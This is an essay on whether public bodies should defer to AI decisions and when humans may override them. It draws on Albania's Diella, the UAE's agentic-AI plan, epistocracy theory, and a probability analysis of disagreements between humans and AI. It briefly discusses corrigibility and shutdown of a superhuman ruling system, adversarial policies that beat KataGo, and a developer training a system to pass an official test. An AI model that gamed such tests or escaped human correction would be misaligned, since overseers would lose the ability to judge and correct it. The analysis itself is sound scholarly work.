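# Deferring to AI in Public Decisions and the Legitimacy of Human Override

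## What does it mean to let an AI decide for the public?

Public bodies use automated systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who waits for trial at home and which families a social worker visits. Some of these systems are simple scoring formulas, and others use large AI models that read documents, draft replies and carry out tasks. Their role ranges from showing an official a number to making the decision. A public decision is made in the name of a political community and binds, or materially affects, people who did not individually agree to it. This definition includes a county's choice to investigate a family but not a shopper's choice to follow a website's recommendation.

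As AI systems come to outperform specialists at more tasks, it becomes harder to tell which is right when they disagree. Sometimes a system produces a surprising output, meaning one that competent people, given the information they have, judge to be probably wrong. The output may be a mistake, or it may reflect something in the data that those people missed. An official may be unable to tell which at the time but still has to act, and that decision will affect people who had no say in it.

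### Advice, defaults and binding outputs

Delegation means giving a system a role in a public decision. The weakest form is advice. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, the management professor Santoro (2026) discusses an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a machine-learning system combines administrative records into risk scores that support child-welfare screening, and a person reads the score and decides.

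A default is stronger, because the system's output stands unless somebody changes it. Kentucky adopted such a default for bail in 2011, when House Bill 463 made release without money bail the presumption for defendants whom a risk-assessment tool rated low or moderate risk. Judges could still depart from the presumption if they gave a reason, but a judge who did nothing unusual followed the tool.

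A binding output takes effect without a person having to approve it. Arkansas and Idaho replaced nurses with algorithms that assessed who was eligible for home care and how much care each person would get. In a commentary for Project Syndicate, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, write that people with cerebral palsy, quadriplegia and multiple sclerosis lost between 20% and 50% of their care overnight as a result. Most binding outputs are far more routine. Los Angeles and New York, for example, use AI-enabled systems to adjust traffic signals without anyone approving each change.

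These labels describe roles on paper, and practice can differ. If screeners accept every score they see, the scores are effectively binding, even if they are officially advice. Santoro also argues that earlier choices limit what a reviewer at the end of the chain can review, including what the system optimises, which data it uses and which trade-offs its designers accepted. He supports this with reasoning and an imagined city, not counts of how often officials change an output, so he shows how review can become a formality, but not how often it does. Judging how much a government has delegated therefore requires knowing what officials do with the outputs as well as what the rules permit.

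### Two kinds of override

People can override a system at two levels. In a case override, a person reverses or disregards the system's output in one case, even if that output is only advice. A Kentucky judge does this by setting money bail for a defendant with a low risk score, as does an Allegheny screener who closes a report despite a high score. In a system override, someone suspends, changes or withdraws the whole system. Courts in Arkansas and Idaho did this when they ordered the states to stop using the home-care algorithms.

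Reversing a single output requires a different justification from withdrawing the tool altogether. A judge can reverse one output because the tool lacked one fact, such as a threat the defendant made that morning, and still think the tool is excellent. Withdrawing the tool also affects everyone whose case it was handling well, so it requires evidence about the tool's performance across many cases. But if the fault lies in the system's objective, such as a benefits system designed to save money at the expense of need, officials can correct outputs one at a time for years without fixing the cause.

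An override is an exercise of public power. A judge who sets bail despite a low risk score may keep someone in jail whom the default would have released, and that person can fairly ask why. Following the score also needs a justification, so officials who are unsure cannot treat either choice as neutral.

### What governments were doing in late 2026

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is software that carries out a chain of steps towards a goal without waiting for a person to approve each one. The government's statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Khaleej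 Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is no longer a tool".

That sounds like binding output across half a state. But the same official statement also calls AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which sounds like advice. The statement doesn't list the services concerned, classify them by degree of delegation or specify who may reverse an agent's output. It does set out a phased rollout, with continuous assessment of performance and impact, and a taskforce under Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs. The government will also assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the new standards, so an official who pauses a doubtful system may get a worse review.

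Work on the plan moved quickly in its first month. The prime minister reviewed the project in May, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Al Gergawi presented the federal framework to more than 400 senior officials on 20 May. These reports cover targets and organisation, but not how many decisions agents have taken. The two-year deadline is not until spring 2028.

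Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the UAE's plan reckless. They expect one faulty agent to harm thousands of people before anyone notices, a long sequence of automated steps to hide where the fault arose, and citizens to have to prove the state wrong. Their evidence comes from older systems inside single agencies, including Robodebt, Australia's discredited automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. These cases are good evidence that automated government can fail badly, but weaker evidence about a programme whose safeguards outsiders have not yet been able to examine. They also describe the UAE's agents as working "without human intervention", but the official text uses that phrase to describe what AI models can do today, not to promise that every service will work that way. Their worry about speed, however, is based on the government's own statements.

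Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian state's portal for online services. The national information-society agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his cabinet and said that it would take all decisions on public tenders, which would become "100-percent corruption-free", as Dawn (2025) reported. The plan appeared to make an AI's decisions on public spending binding, though Diella ended up with a smaller role.

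Rama's case for the machine was about impartiality and had little to do with expertise. He liked to say that Albania is a nation of cousins, where everybody knows somebody, and that technology has no friends and accepts no coffee.

The government began to scale back its claims about Diella's role within days. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that on 18 September the government played parliament a video of the avatar, whose script said that Diella was "not here to replace people, but to help them". By February 2026, Rama was saying that he had delegated only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays reporting by El País. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un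 escándalo* (2026) reports that, a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and her colleagues had barely finished writing the technical specifications.

Prosecutors had meanwhile charged AKSHI's director and others over allegedly rigged tenders. ABC Color found no indication that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing, and the charges remain allegations. They still bear on Rama's argument because, even if software has no cousins to favor, the people who build it, feed it data and maintain it do.

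Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made the prime minister responsible for setting up Diella, the "virtual minister". The Court dismissed the petition on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the Court held that Diella is a data-processing platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It also held that a technological system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials. Under the ruling, responsibility stays with the official who holds the power, and it must be possible to suspend the system if there is a risk that its data has been manipulated or compromised. The suspension requirement makes room for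 a system override.

The majority dismissed the petition mainly because the decrees addressed one person and laid down no general rule, and because the deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. One judge who agreed with the result thought the lack of a general rule was enough by itself. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, would have struck the provisions down, according to the news report *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The decision did not depend on the Court's strong remarks about AI, so it is uncertain how far they would govern a later dispute over an actual contract.

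In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, the government's account from its Media and Information Agency, states that decision-making will remain human. Work on the new electronic system had yet to start. Diella is to supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, and a second system, Gjoni, is to join it. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports Rama as saying that, contrary to what people had first heard, the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen and anyone with concerns could check it by hand.

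Diella still does the job it had before it was given the title of minister. It handles about 20,000 interactions a day on e-Albania, according to a video message in the avatar's voice transcribed in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. None of these accounts describes a tender that Diella decided, and the word "supervise" leaves open how much will be delegated to it. Diella would be giving advice if it flagged suspicious bids for an official to investigate, but its judgment would be the default if those bids were excluded unless an official restored them.

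### Accuracy, authority and legitimacy

The dispute over Diella mixed three questions, as such disputes usually do, and answering one would not have settled the other two. Rama spoke about whether the system's decisions would be free of corruption. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if it made a mistake. The deputies who went to court argued about what the President had the power to create.

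One question is whether the AI's output is likely to be true or, if it is a recommendation, likely to be right. Track records, tests and knowledge of how the system works all help answer it. Epistemic deference means believing something because it comes from a more reliable source, and people sensibly do this every day with doctors and weather forecasts.

Letting an AI decide for the public also raises a question about political authority, the right to make decisions that others have a duty to obey. Accuracy does not obviously give a decision-maker that right. Even the best weather forecaster in the country has no right to order people to carry umbrellas, while a tax assessment with an error in it normally binds the taxpayer until somebody corrects it. Political philosophers have long disputed whether greater competence could ever ground a right to decide, and an AI's benchmark results cannot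 settle that dispute.

Legitimacy is the justified standing of a decision or a decision-maker. Assessing it means examining the institution as much as the machine. An agency might use a very accurate tool without any legal basis, or without giving the people affected a way to respond, while a lawful and accountable agency might use a mediocre one. Legitimacy also differs from public acceptance. A survey of citizens' trust in an automated system measures its perceived legitimacy, but people can trust an arrangement that isn't justified or distrust one that is.

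A hypothetical case shows how the questions differ. Suppose a public river authority, which stores water for a valley's towns and farms, takes advice from an AI planning system whose recommendations have been right 98% of the time. The system now recommends releasing a third of the reservoir's water before a season that every forecaster expects to be dry, and the authority's engineers cannot see why it recommends this.

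The advice seems backwards, since people normally save water before a drought. A broken sensor or a badly specified goal could explain it, but so could a real danger in the data that the engineers have not understood. The 98% figure covers all the system's past recommendations, and working out how far it applies to one this strange requires a probability calculation.

Because the system only advises, the gates stay shut until somebody orders them open. If the authority had made the output a default, the gates would open unless an engineer intervened in time, and if the output were binding, they would open regardless. Keeping the water against the system's advice is a case override. Taking the planning system out of service is a system override, and it also loses the authority any correct advice the system would have given next month.

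Even if the advice is correct, it does not follow that the authority must obey it, or that the farmers downstream must accept the loss of their water on the system's word. The farmers did not agree to the release, and they will want to know the reason for it. So far, the only reason the authority can give is that the system recommended it. The authority cannot wait indefinitely for a better reason, because the water has to be released before the season starts, and a delay past that date has the same effect as a refusal.

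## Does knowing better give a system the right to decide?

The river authority's planning system has been right 98% of the time, and its engineers have presumably been right less often. If the authority exists to manage water well, it seems odd to give the final decision to whoever is more likely to be wrong. Many people find this reasoning attractive for government in general. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 global survey by IE University researchers in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China but only 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons. These figures measure perceived legitimacy and don't show whether the respondents had a good argument.

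Philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. The case for giving that role to a machine runs as follows:

1. Some answers to political questions are better than others.
2. An AI system finds the better answers more reliably than people do.
3. Whoever finds the better answers more reliably should decide.
4. Therefore, the AI system should decide.

This argument adapts an older one about a knowledgeable elite, which *Estlund on Epistocracy* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2012) sets out in a similar form. Replacing the elite with a machine makes the second premise easier to believe, but not the third.

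### Are there better answers, and can a system find them?

The first premise is hard to reject. Some democrats do so by treating political answers as matters of personal preference, but Viehoff (2016) points out in *Authority and Expertise* that people who criticise politicians and choose among candidates assume that some decisions are better than others. The premise is also fairly modest, since it would still be true if several plans for the reservoir were equally good, as long as some other plan was worse.

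The competence argument, that a system should decide because it knows better, runs into trouble if the system is supposed to know what the people want. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) study tools that use language models to summarise public opinion, and they argue that a collective will does not exist apart from the procedures that represent it. They recall a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a supercomputer interviews one voter and then decides who should run the country. If they are right, nobody could show that this computer measured the people's will more accurately than an election does, because there is no separate fact to compare both with. In that case, the competence argument has to be about what is good or right for people to do. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI summaries of public opinion to help a public understand itself, but they warn against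 making them binding.

The second premise does not distinguish knowing facts from knowing what to do. Viehoff imagines a doctor on a plane who is physically unable to treat a passenger having a heart attack, so he directs someone else. The helper should do what the doctor says, but only because the helper already has a duty to save the passenger. The doctor needs no special insight into whether that duty exists. Governments usually claim more authority than this doctor. A law that requires parents to send their children to school settles what the parents must do, all things considered, so whoever makes it has to weigh competing goods as well as predict results.

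In the valley, whether the dam will hold is a question of fact, while whether to risk a harvest to protect a town is largely a question of values. A system's 98% record at predicting river levels is excellent evidence that it can judge the dam, but very little evidence that it can judge how to weigh the harvest. The second premise requires a system that is better at both, and evidence that a system is better at questions of value is much harder to get.

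Critics of human epistocracy doubt this premise for other reasons. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a diverse group deliberating together knows more than the experts within it. Others raise the demographic objection that politically knowledgeable people may share other traits that spoil their judgement, as Gibbons explains in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* maintains that this objection rests partly on questionable empirical assumptions. A machine belongs to no social class, but its makers and training data could give it similar biases. These doubts all concern whether a particular ruler is competent, and a good enough system could in principle overcome them. The next question is therefore whether the conclusion follows if the second premise is true.

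### Experts and bosses

The philosopher David Estlund, who introduced the word "epistocracy" in its current sense, thinks that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule. In his 2008 book he accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he calls the step from their knowledge to a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. Similarly, a weather forecaster may know better than others whether it will rain but has no right to make people carry umbrellas. Getting from the knowledge to the right requires a further principle, which the third premise assumes without argument.

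The third premise lacks support, and Estlund also gives a reason to think it is false. He holds that political power is legitimate only if it is "justifiable in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view". A qualified point of view is, roughly, a reasonable one, and a reasonable view can be mistaken. Reasonable people disagree about who the political experts are, so a government cannot justify its power over them by saying that the experts are in charge, even if this is true.

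Suppose the valley's residents were asked to accept the planning system's rule on these terms. A resident who denied that rainfall raises rivers would probably not count as qualified, so her objection would not matter. But a farmer might accept every flood forecast and still deny that the system is a better judge than he is of what a harvest is worth to the valley. His objection looks reasonable, and on Estlund's account it is enough to stop the system's supposed wisdom from justifying its rule.

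Estlund does care about good decisions. In his *Reply to Commentators* he discusses David Enoch's suggestion that Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, comes close to judging democracy by its consequences. The theory counts only "qualified" objections to a form of rule, and the trouble is deciding which those are. Mulligan, in a paper for *Social Theory and Practice*, argues that Estlund's objections to rule by those who know better are also fatal to democracy and every other plausible form of government. Reasonable people dispute majority rule as well, and if their objections count, nobody may rule. A democrat can answer that equal votes rank no citizen's judgement above another's, so there is less for anyone to object to. That answer has some force, but it requires an account of which objections are reasonable, and Mulligan is right that the theory needs a better one.

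Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that the acceptability requirement fails to block every epistocratic argument, and he criticizes Estlund for considering too few kinds of epistocracy. He then offers a different reason to reject the third premise, which is that the choice of who decides can change the options available. Ordinary people picking the second-best option from a much better set could do better than experts picking the best option from a poor one.

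Something like this could easily happen in the valley. If the system alone sets the releases, it chooses among release schedules, but if the farmers have a vote, one of them might offer to leave a field fallow in exchange for compensation, a plan that no schedule contained. The system could therefore be the best judge of every plan it is given and still leave the valley worse off. Lippert-Rasmussen rightly calls his argument modest. In an emergency the machine might have the wider set of options, because it can act before most of them close. Still, he shows that even for someone who cares only about results, the more reliable decision-maker may not be the better one to put in charge.

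### Authority as a service

The missing principle might come from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The helper on the plane has reason to save the passenger and can do it better by following the doctor, so the helper ought to obey. Raz also thinks a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers, which is known as pre-emption.

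Raz's theory of authority accommodates an AI more easily than any other major theory. It does not require the authority to be human, or its subjects to have consented or voted. Nor do the subjects have to understand the authority's reasoning. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a preprint on rule by superhuman systems, Rost (2026) reads Raz as requiring only that they can assess its track record. If the engineers have reason to prevent a flood, and they prevent more floods by following the system than by following their own judgement, then Raz's theory seems to imply that they should follow it.

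Viehoff builds his own version of the service argument and shows how hard its conditions are to meet in politics. In this version, an expert's authority exists to make up for the subject's unreliability. It can do that only if the subject is reliable enough at picking out the expert, because someone who chooses experts as badly as he chooses policies gains nothing by following one.

An invented example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose a resident judges water questions correctly 70% of the time, while a genuine expert system is right 90% of the time. Let *r* be the chance that he picks the genuine expert as his guide, and suppose a wrongly chosen guide is right half the time. If he defers, he is right with probability 0.9*r* + 0.5(1 − *r*), which exceeds his own 70% whenever *r* is above 50%. If a wrongly chosen guide is right only 20% of the time, *r* has to be above about 71%.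 Viehoff says people must usually be quite a bit better at identifying the expert than at judging the issue. That is too strict when wrongly chosen guides do little harm, but roughly right when they are dangerous.

Viehoff thinks that people are especially poor at identifying moral experts. Somebody who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and patients who know no medicine can compare doctors' success rates. But people can assess a moral track record only by their own moral judgement, which is what they were hoping to improve on. He allows one exception. If a person keeps finding, after long reflection, that someone else's quick verdicts were right, she has grounds to trust those verdicts when she lacks time to reflect. An individual user could come to trust a system in the same way.

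Political authority requires more, because the same authority has to bind most members of a community. People with different values will reach different considered judgements, so they will reliably identify different experts. On reflection, the farmer may endorse one system's verdicts and the townspeople another's. They would then have reason to obey different systems, and neither system would have authority over the whole valley.

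A government might avoid this by telling everybody to obey whichever system scores highest on an official test, without asking them to understand why. Viehoff expects such rules to become less reliable over time. Once a visible mark of expertise brings power, people have an incentive to acquire the mark without the expertise, and subjects who never knew what it stood for cannot tell when it has become worthless. With AI, the obvious worry is that a developer will train a system to pass the test. *Finding the Epistocrats* (Kogelmann 2022) similarly argues that there is no way to identify which human voters are politically competent.

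An AI makes some of this easier. Everyone in the valley can see whether the town flooded, including people who disagree about everything else, so it is quite possible for them to agree on the AI's track record on facts. Viehoff accepts that if citizens already have a democratically imposed duty to limit infection, a chief scientist's instructions on how to do it may bind them. His argument is much stronger against a system that sets the valley's priorities than against one that works out how to meet priorities the valley has already set.

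He also separates two things that expertise might justify. It might give people a duty to obey the expert, which he rejects for politics. Or it might be a good reason to appoint the expert to an office whose authority comes from elsewhere, such as the need to coordinate or the fairness of an election. In the second case, only the legislators who fill the office need to recognise the expert. A parliament could therefore give the planning system a legal role because it forecasts well, and the duty to comply would come from parliament's law. If parliament chose a worse system by mistake, that system's outputs would have the same legal force. This fits the Albanian ruling on Diella, which left all legal powers with officials.

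### Could a people still achieve anything under an AI ruler?

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) divides the reasons against epistocratic approaches, or rule by experts, into instrumental and non-instrumental ones. An instrumental reason is that expert rule may worsen inequality, and a non-instrumental one is that it may amount to domination, which is objectionable however good the outcomes. The instrumental reasons weaken as an AI gets better at deciding.

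Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, uses the case of an AI ruler to set aside instrumental objections to epistocracy. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to it. He is plainly right about some of the objections above. The definition rules out Landemore's wiser group, and a system that really outperforms everyone cannot have biases bad enough to cancel its advantage. Viehoff's objection is harder to dismiss, because a system can be the best judge while the people under it have no reliable way to tell.

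Donahue's own objection would apply even if they could tell. He argues that every form of epistocracy denies a people adequate opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means a people as a body, since individuals could still be brave or generous under any ruler. For example, one country might abolish slavery after its citizens campaign for decades, and another because a machine orders it and everybody complies. The freed people are equally free in both, but only the first country has done something it can be proud of.

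This is a real loss, but how much it should count is a separate question. Few people would ask an enslaved person to wait for freedom so that her neighbours could achieve it themselves. The objection is more persuasive as a reason to preserve collective choice over generations than as a reason to accept a worse answer in an urgent case.

Whether it also covers limited delegation depends on what counts as "adequate". A country loses no significant opportunity for moral achievement by letting software time its traffic signals, and it loses none by receiving a flood forecast. Advice can even add to a country's moral achievements, because a public that hears an unwelcome recommendation, argues about it and then acts on it has achieved something. But a system with binding authority to decide which communities go without water in a drought would take over the kind of choice by which people later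 judge a country.

Delegation can also use up the opportunity gradually, since a government that made a hundred small transfers of power might leave few serious questions for its citizens. Donahue's objection therefore gives a reason to watch the total amount of delegation, which is hard for officials who approve systems one at a time. Overriding individual decisions would not solve this problem, because an official who overrules a system on a citizen's benefit claim may do justice without the people achieving anything collectively.

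### Narrow expert rule and central banks

Governments already delegate some of their power to expert bodies, and Jeffrey, in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, thinks they should delegate more. She defends limited epistocracy, in which expert institutions issue binding directives within a field such as public health or climate science. These fields have their own standards for who counts as an expert, so she can avoid the dispute over moral expertise. She proposes, for example, merging the US National Weather Service with FEMA, the federal emergency agency, so that the agency's powers would take effect automatically when forecasters found an emergency. A president or governor now has to declare the emergency first, and she recalls that people blamed Louisiana's governor and New Orleans's mayor for delay after Hurricane Katrina.

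That proposal comes very close to making the output binding, and the speed is a real advantage. Jeffrey is less convincing when she says that some institutions already rule because of their expertise. Her main example is the World Trade Organization. She thinks its ruling on the European Union's ban on seal products binds because the WTO is the expert body. But governments gave the WTO its role by treaty, which is enough to explain why the ruling binds, so Viehoff would call the WTO an office staffed by experts.

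Jeffrey takes seriously the complaint that her institutions would silence people. If citizens ought to believe an institution because it knows best, and ought to obey it too, they seem to have no reasonable way to object. During Liberia's Ebola outbreak in 2014, officials working with health experts treated resistance to the state's measures as a compliance problem, although some of it came from people who valued their burial rites and traditional healers. Jeffrey suggests that expert directives should offer different ways to comply, to suit people who rank their values differently. But she acknowledges that a choice between evacuating and paying a fine would be hard on a religious minority that could not afford the fine.

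Her suggestion works poorly for a reservoir, because the gates cannot be open for the town and shut for the farms at the same time. It works better one step earlier, when the planning system could give the authority one plan that puts flood safety first and another that puts the harvest first, and an elected board could choose between them. The system would then be an adviser again, providing all its information about water, and the board would decide what the water is for.

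Central banks are the best existing model for giving experts the power to decide rather than just advise. Rost explains that legislatures let unelected economists set interest rates largely because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain. The economists' distance from that temptation matters as well as their expertise. Edi Rama made much the same case for Diella when he praised technology for having no friends. Central banks publish minutes, their leaders testify to legislators, and politicians can eventually replace those leaders. Legislators with staff economists can also check whether inflation is on target.

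The comparison with central banks supports binding delegation where a legislature sets a clear goal and outsiders can see whether the system meets it. A system that kept flood risk below a level fixed by law would resemble a central bank, but one that decided how much flood risk a harvest is worth would resemble a bank that chose its own inflation target and then judged its own performance. Even the first system would get its power from the law that created it, so the comparison does not support the third premise. It shows how a community can get most of the benefit of superior competence without accepting that competence confers a right to rule.

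### Do rulers and ruled need comparable minds?

Rost thinks this solution breaks down if the gap in ability is large enough. He argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody noticed the assumption because it has always been true. To test what happens without it, he imagines a single system that is far better than any human or human institution at most of what governments do. He makes the case favourable to the system. It tries to fulfil its mandate, a constitution limits it to one domain, human institutions may suspend it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it.

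He then applies six tests, and finds that the arrangement fails four of them in ways that come from its structure.

| Test | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A defensible theory of rightful authority supports the arrangement | Fails; needs new theory |
| Non-domination | The governed can effectively contest the system's power | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level that can use it well, within firm limits | Fails; better design may help |
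| Resilience | Government keeps working if the system breaks down | Fails; better design may help |
| Accountability | People can see what the system does, demand reasons and impose consequences | Depends mainly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress; disputed |

Rost takes his tests from democratic and republican theory, which raises the worry that they guarantee his conclusion. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and the European Commission leaving some domination in place. This shows that the tests can be passed, but it doesn't remove the worry about legitimacy, where he asks whether citizens can follow the reasoning of a system that he has in effect defined as too clever to follow. His better reply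 is that the failure may reveal a limit of the theories as much as a fault in the system, which is a reasonable lesson to draw from an extreme case.

A bigger gap in Rost's argument is the step from "far more capable" to "impossible to understand". Rost separates reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that no human could follow. The reasoning behind COMPAS, a risk score that Wisconsin judges could consult at sentencing, was hidden because its developer claimed a trade secret. Rost expects a superhuman system's reasoning to be beyond human understanding, since the system would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways that people can follow. But finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A mathematician may need years to discover a proof that a colleague can verify in a week, and a planning system might detect a failing dam wall that no engineer had suspected, which engineers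 could then check by drilling where the system indicated. Many political questions have no such check, so Rost may be right about those. He accepts that the failure on legitimacy would become a technical problem if the reasoning turned out to be merely hidden.

The resilience failure results in large part from his decision to imagine one system rather than several that check each other, as he acknowledges. The subsidiarity failure is more worrying because it doesn't require superintelligence and could happen in ordinary agencies using ordinary software. A legislature sees a system doing well and gives it another task, then another, and every step is lawful. Emergencies speed this up, and nobody can say exactly where one domain ends and the next begins.

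It is also doubtful that government has depended on comparable minds. Jeffrey notes that a body such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change can know things that none of its members fully grasps, and governments have worked with such bodies for decades. They have needed some independent way to judge how well the experts are doing. Rost's most useful argument is that without one, checks that usually fail separately all fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still face hard questions in parliament, and a parliament that dislikes the answers can still replace the bank's governor. But if nobody outside a system can evaluate its performance, the people asking the questions cannot judge the answers, and the people with the power to dismiss it cannot tell whether they should.

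The same weakness would undermine the service conception, which relies on a track record that people can assess. Rost points out that a powerful system changes the world it acts on, which makes it hard to know what would have happened otherwise. Rost adds that the system might also influence the measures people use to judge it. A much simpler system can raise the first problem. When the valley's system recommends a release and no flood follows, the engineers have to decide whether the release prevented a flood or wasted the water. If they use the system's own model to decide, its 98% record is partly a self-assessment.

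## How likely is a surprising output to be right?

In March 2016, Go players faced much the same problem as the valley's engineers when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2 was one most professionals would not have considered. It looked like a mistake but was strong, and AlphaGo won the game. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* quotes Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who was commentating, as saying that the program made "innovative and dangerous looking moves" that worked.

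AlphaGo's moves looked strange partly because the program picked those that gave it the best chance of winning and ignored the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points, so someone counting points could easily mistake a safe move for a blunder.

Three days later, in game 4, AlphaGo made plain errors. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), writes in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that the program held a strong position for the first half of the game, until Lee played a brilliant move 78 and AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go* relays a report from the venue that some of the program's moves that day looked more like mistakes than strategies. Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* notes that commentators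 had kept wondering earlier in the match whether AlphaGo's unusual moves were mistakes, and usually they weren't. A viewer who had learned from those games to trust the program's odd moves would have trusted move 79 as well.

AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning gave no immediate sign of its mistake. us-patent.info's *Human outsmarts AI* reproduces tweets in which Hassabis says the estimate was about 70% when the program made the mistake and dropped only at move 87. Lee said afterwards that the program had responded badly to an unexpected move, according to the German broadcaster DW.

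In game 5, Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4, while Hassabis wrote that an early move that looked like a mistake could have been a creative new one. AlphaGo won, but that doesn't settle who was right, because a player can win in spite of a bad move. Even in Go, where every game ends with a clear result, the result reflects the whole sequence of moves and is only weak evidence about any one of them.

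AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017. Its successors were stronger but still made plain errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the superhuman program KataGo. It exploited KataGo's poor handling of groups of stones that form a closed loop, and could win even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

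KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary still won 65% of its games against a KataGo network from December 2023. Another won 56% against a network from May 2024, even though that network searched 16 times as much per move. Human players find the positions easy to handle. The extra training seemed to make the attack harder and may have narrowed its range, and later versions of KataGo may do better. But up to 2024, an amateur might still have judged one type of position better than a program that could beat any human in ordinary play.

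Bidders for public contracts can profit from finding weak points in the system that awards them, whereas a reservoir planning system has no opponent looking for situations it handles badly. The contract system's record from before anyone tried to exploit it may therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform afterwards.

### When a system and its users disagree

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a dam wall is sound. The system is right with probability *a*, the engineers are right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the system is right and the engineers are wrong is *a*(1 − *h*), and the chance of the reverse is *h*(1 − *a*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds in the system's favour:

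odds = [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *h*)/*h*]

If a system is right 95% of the time and engineers are right 80% of the time, then in 100 typical cases only the system is right in 19 and only the engineers are right in 4. The system is right in 19 of these 23 disagreements, or 83%. Learning that the engineers disagree should lower confidence in the system from 95% to 83%, but the system is still more likely to be right than they are.

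If the engineers are right 99% of the time, the same system is right in only 16% of disagreements. In this model, the more reliable party is always more likely to be right when the two disagree. But it is difficult to find out which party is more reliable on the question at hand.

Both reliabilities must be for this class of case, not averages over all cases. KataGo's results against human players did not predict how it would handle a loop of stones. The planning system might be right 95% of the time overall but only 60% of the time before a drought, because its training data contained few droughts. If the engineers are right about droughts 80% of the time, the system is right in about 27% of their disagreements, even though its overall average is better than theirs. An average can also overstate the engineers' reliability, since engineers who almost never misjudge an ordinary flood may do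 badly with a kind of flood that the valley has not had before.

Independence often fails too. The system and the engineers may rely on the same faulty gauge, or the developers may have trained the system on the engineers' past decisions. Suppose the system is still right 95% of the time and the engineers 80%, but they make the same mistake in 4 cases out of 100, instead of the 1 that independence implies. That leaves 16 cases in which only the engineers are wrong and 1 in which only the system is, so the system is right in 16 of 17 disagreements, or 94%.

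Shared errors favour the more reliable party in this way because they reduce the number of errors each side makes alone by the same amount, and the more reliable party had fewer to begin with. If the engineers were more reliable, shared errors would favour them instead. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. With independent errors, the system and the engineers are both wrong in 1 of the 77 cases where they agree, or just over 1%. With the shared errors, this rises to 4 of 83, or nearly 5%.

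Most real recommendations involve more than two options, so both sides can be wrong in different ways. If the system and the engineers made independent errors but never gave the same wrong answer, the system would be right in 19 of 24 disagreements, the engineers in 4, and neither in 1. So even if the system's release is a mistake, keeping all the water may also be wrong.

### What a 98% record implies about a strange output

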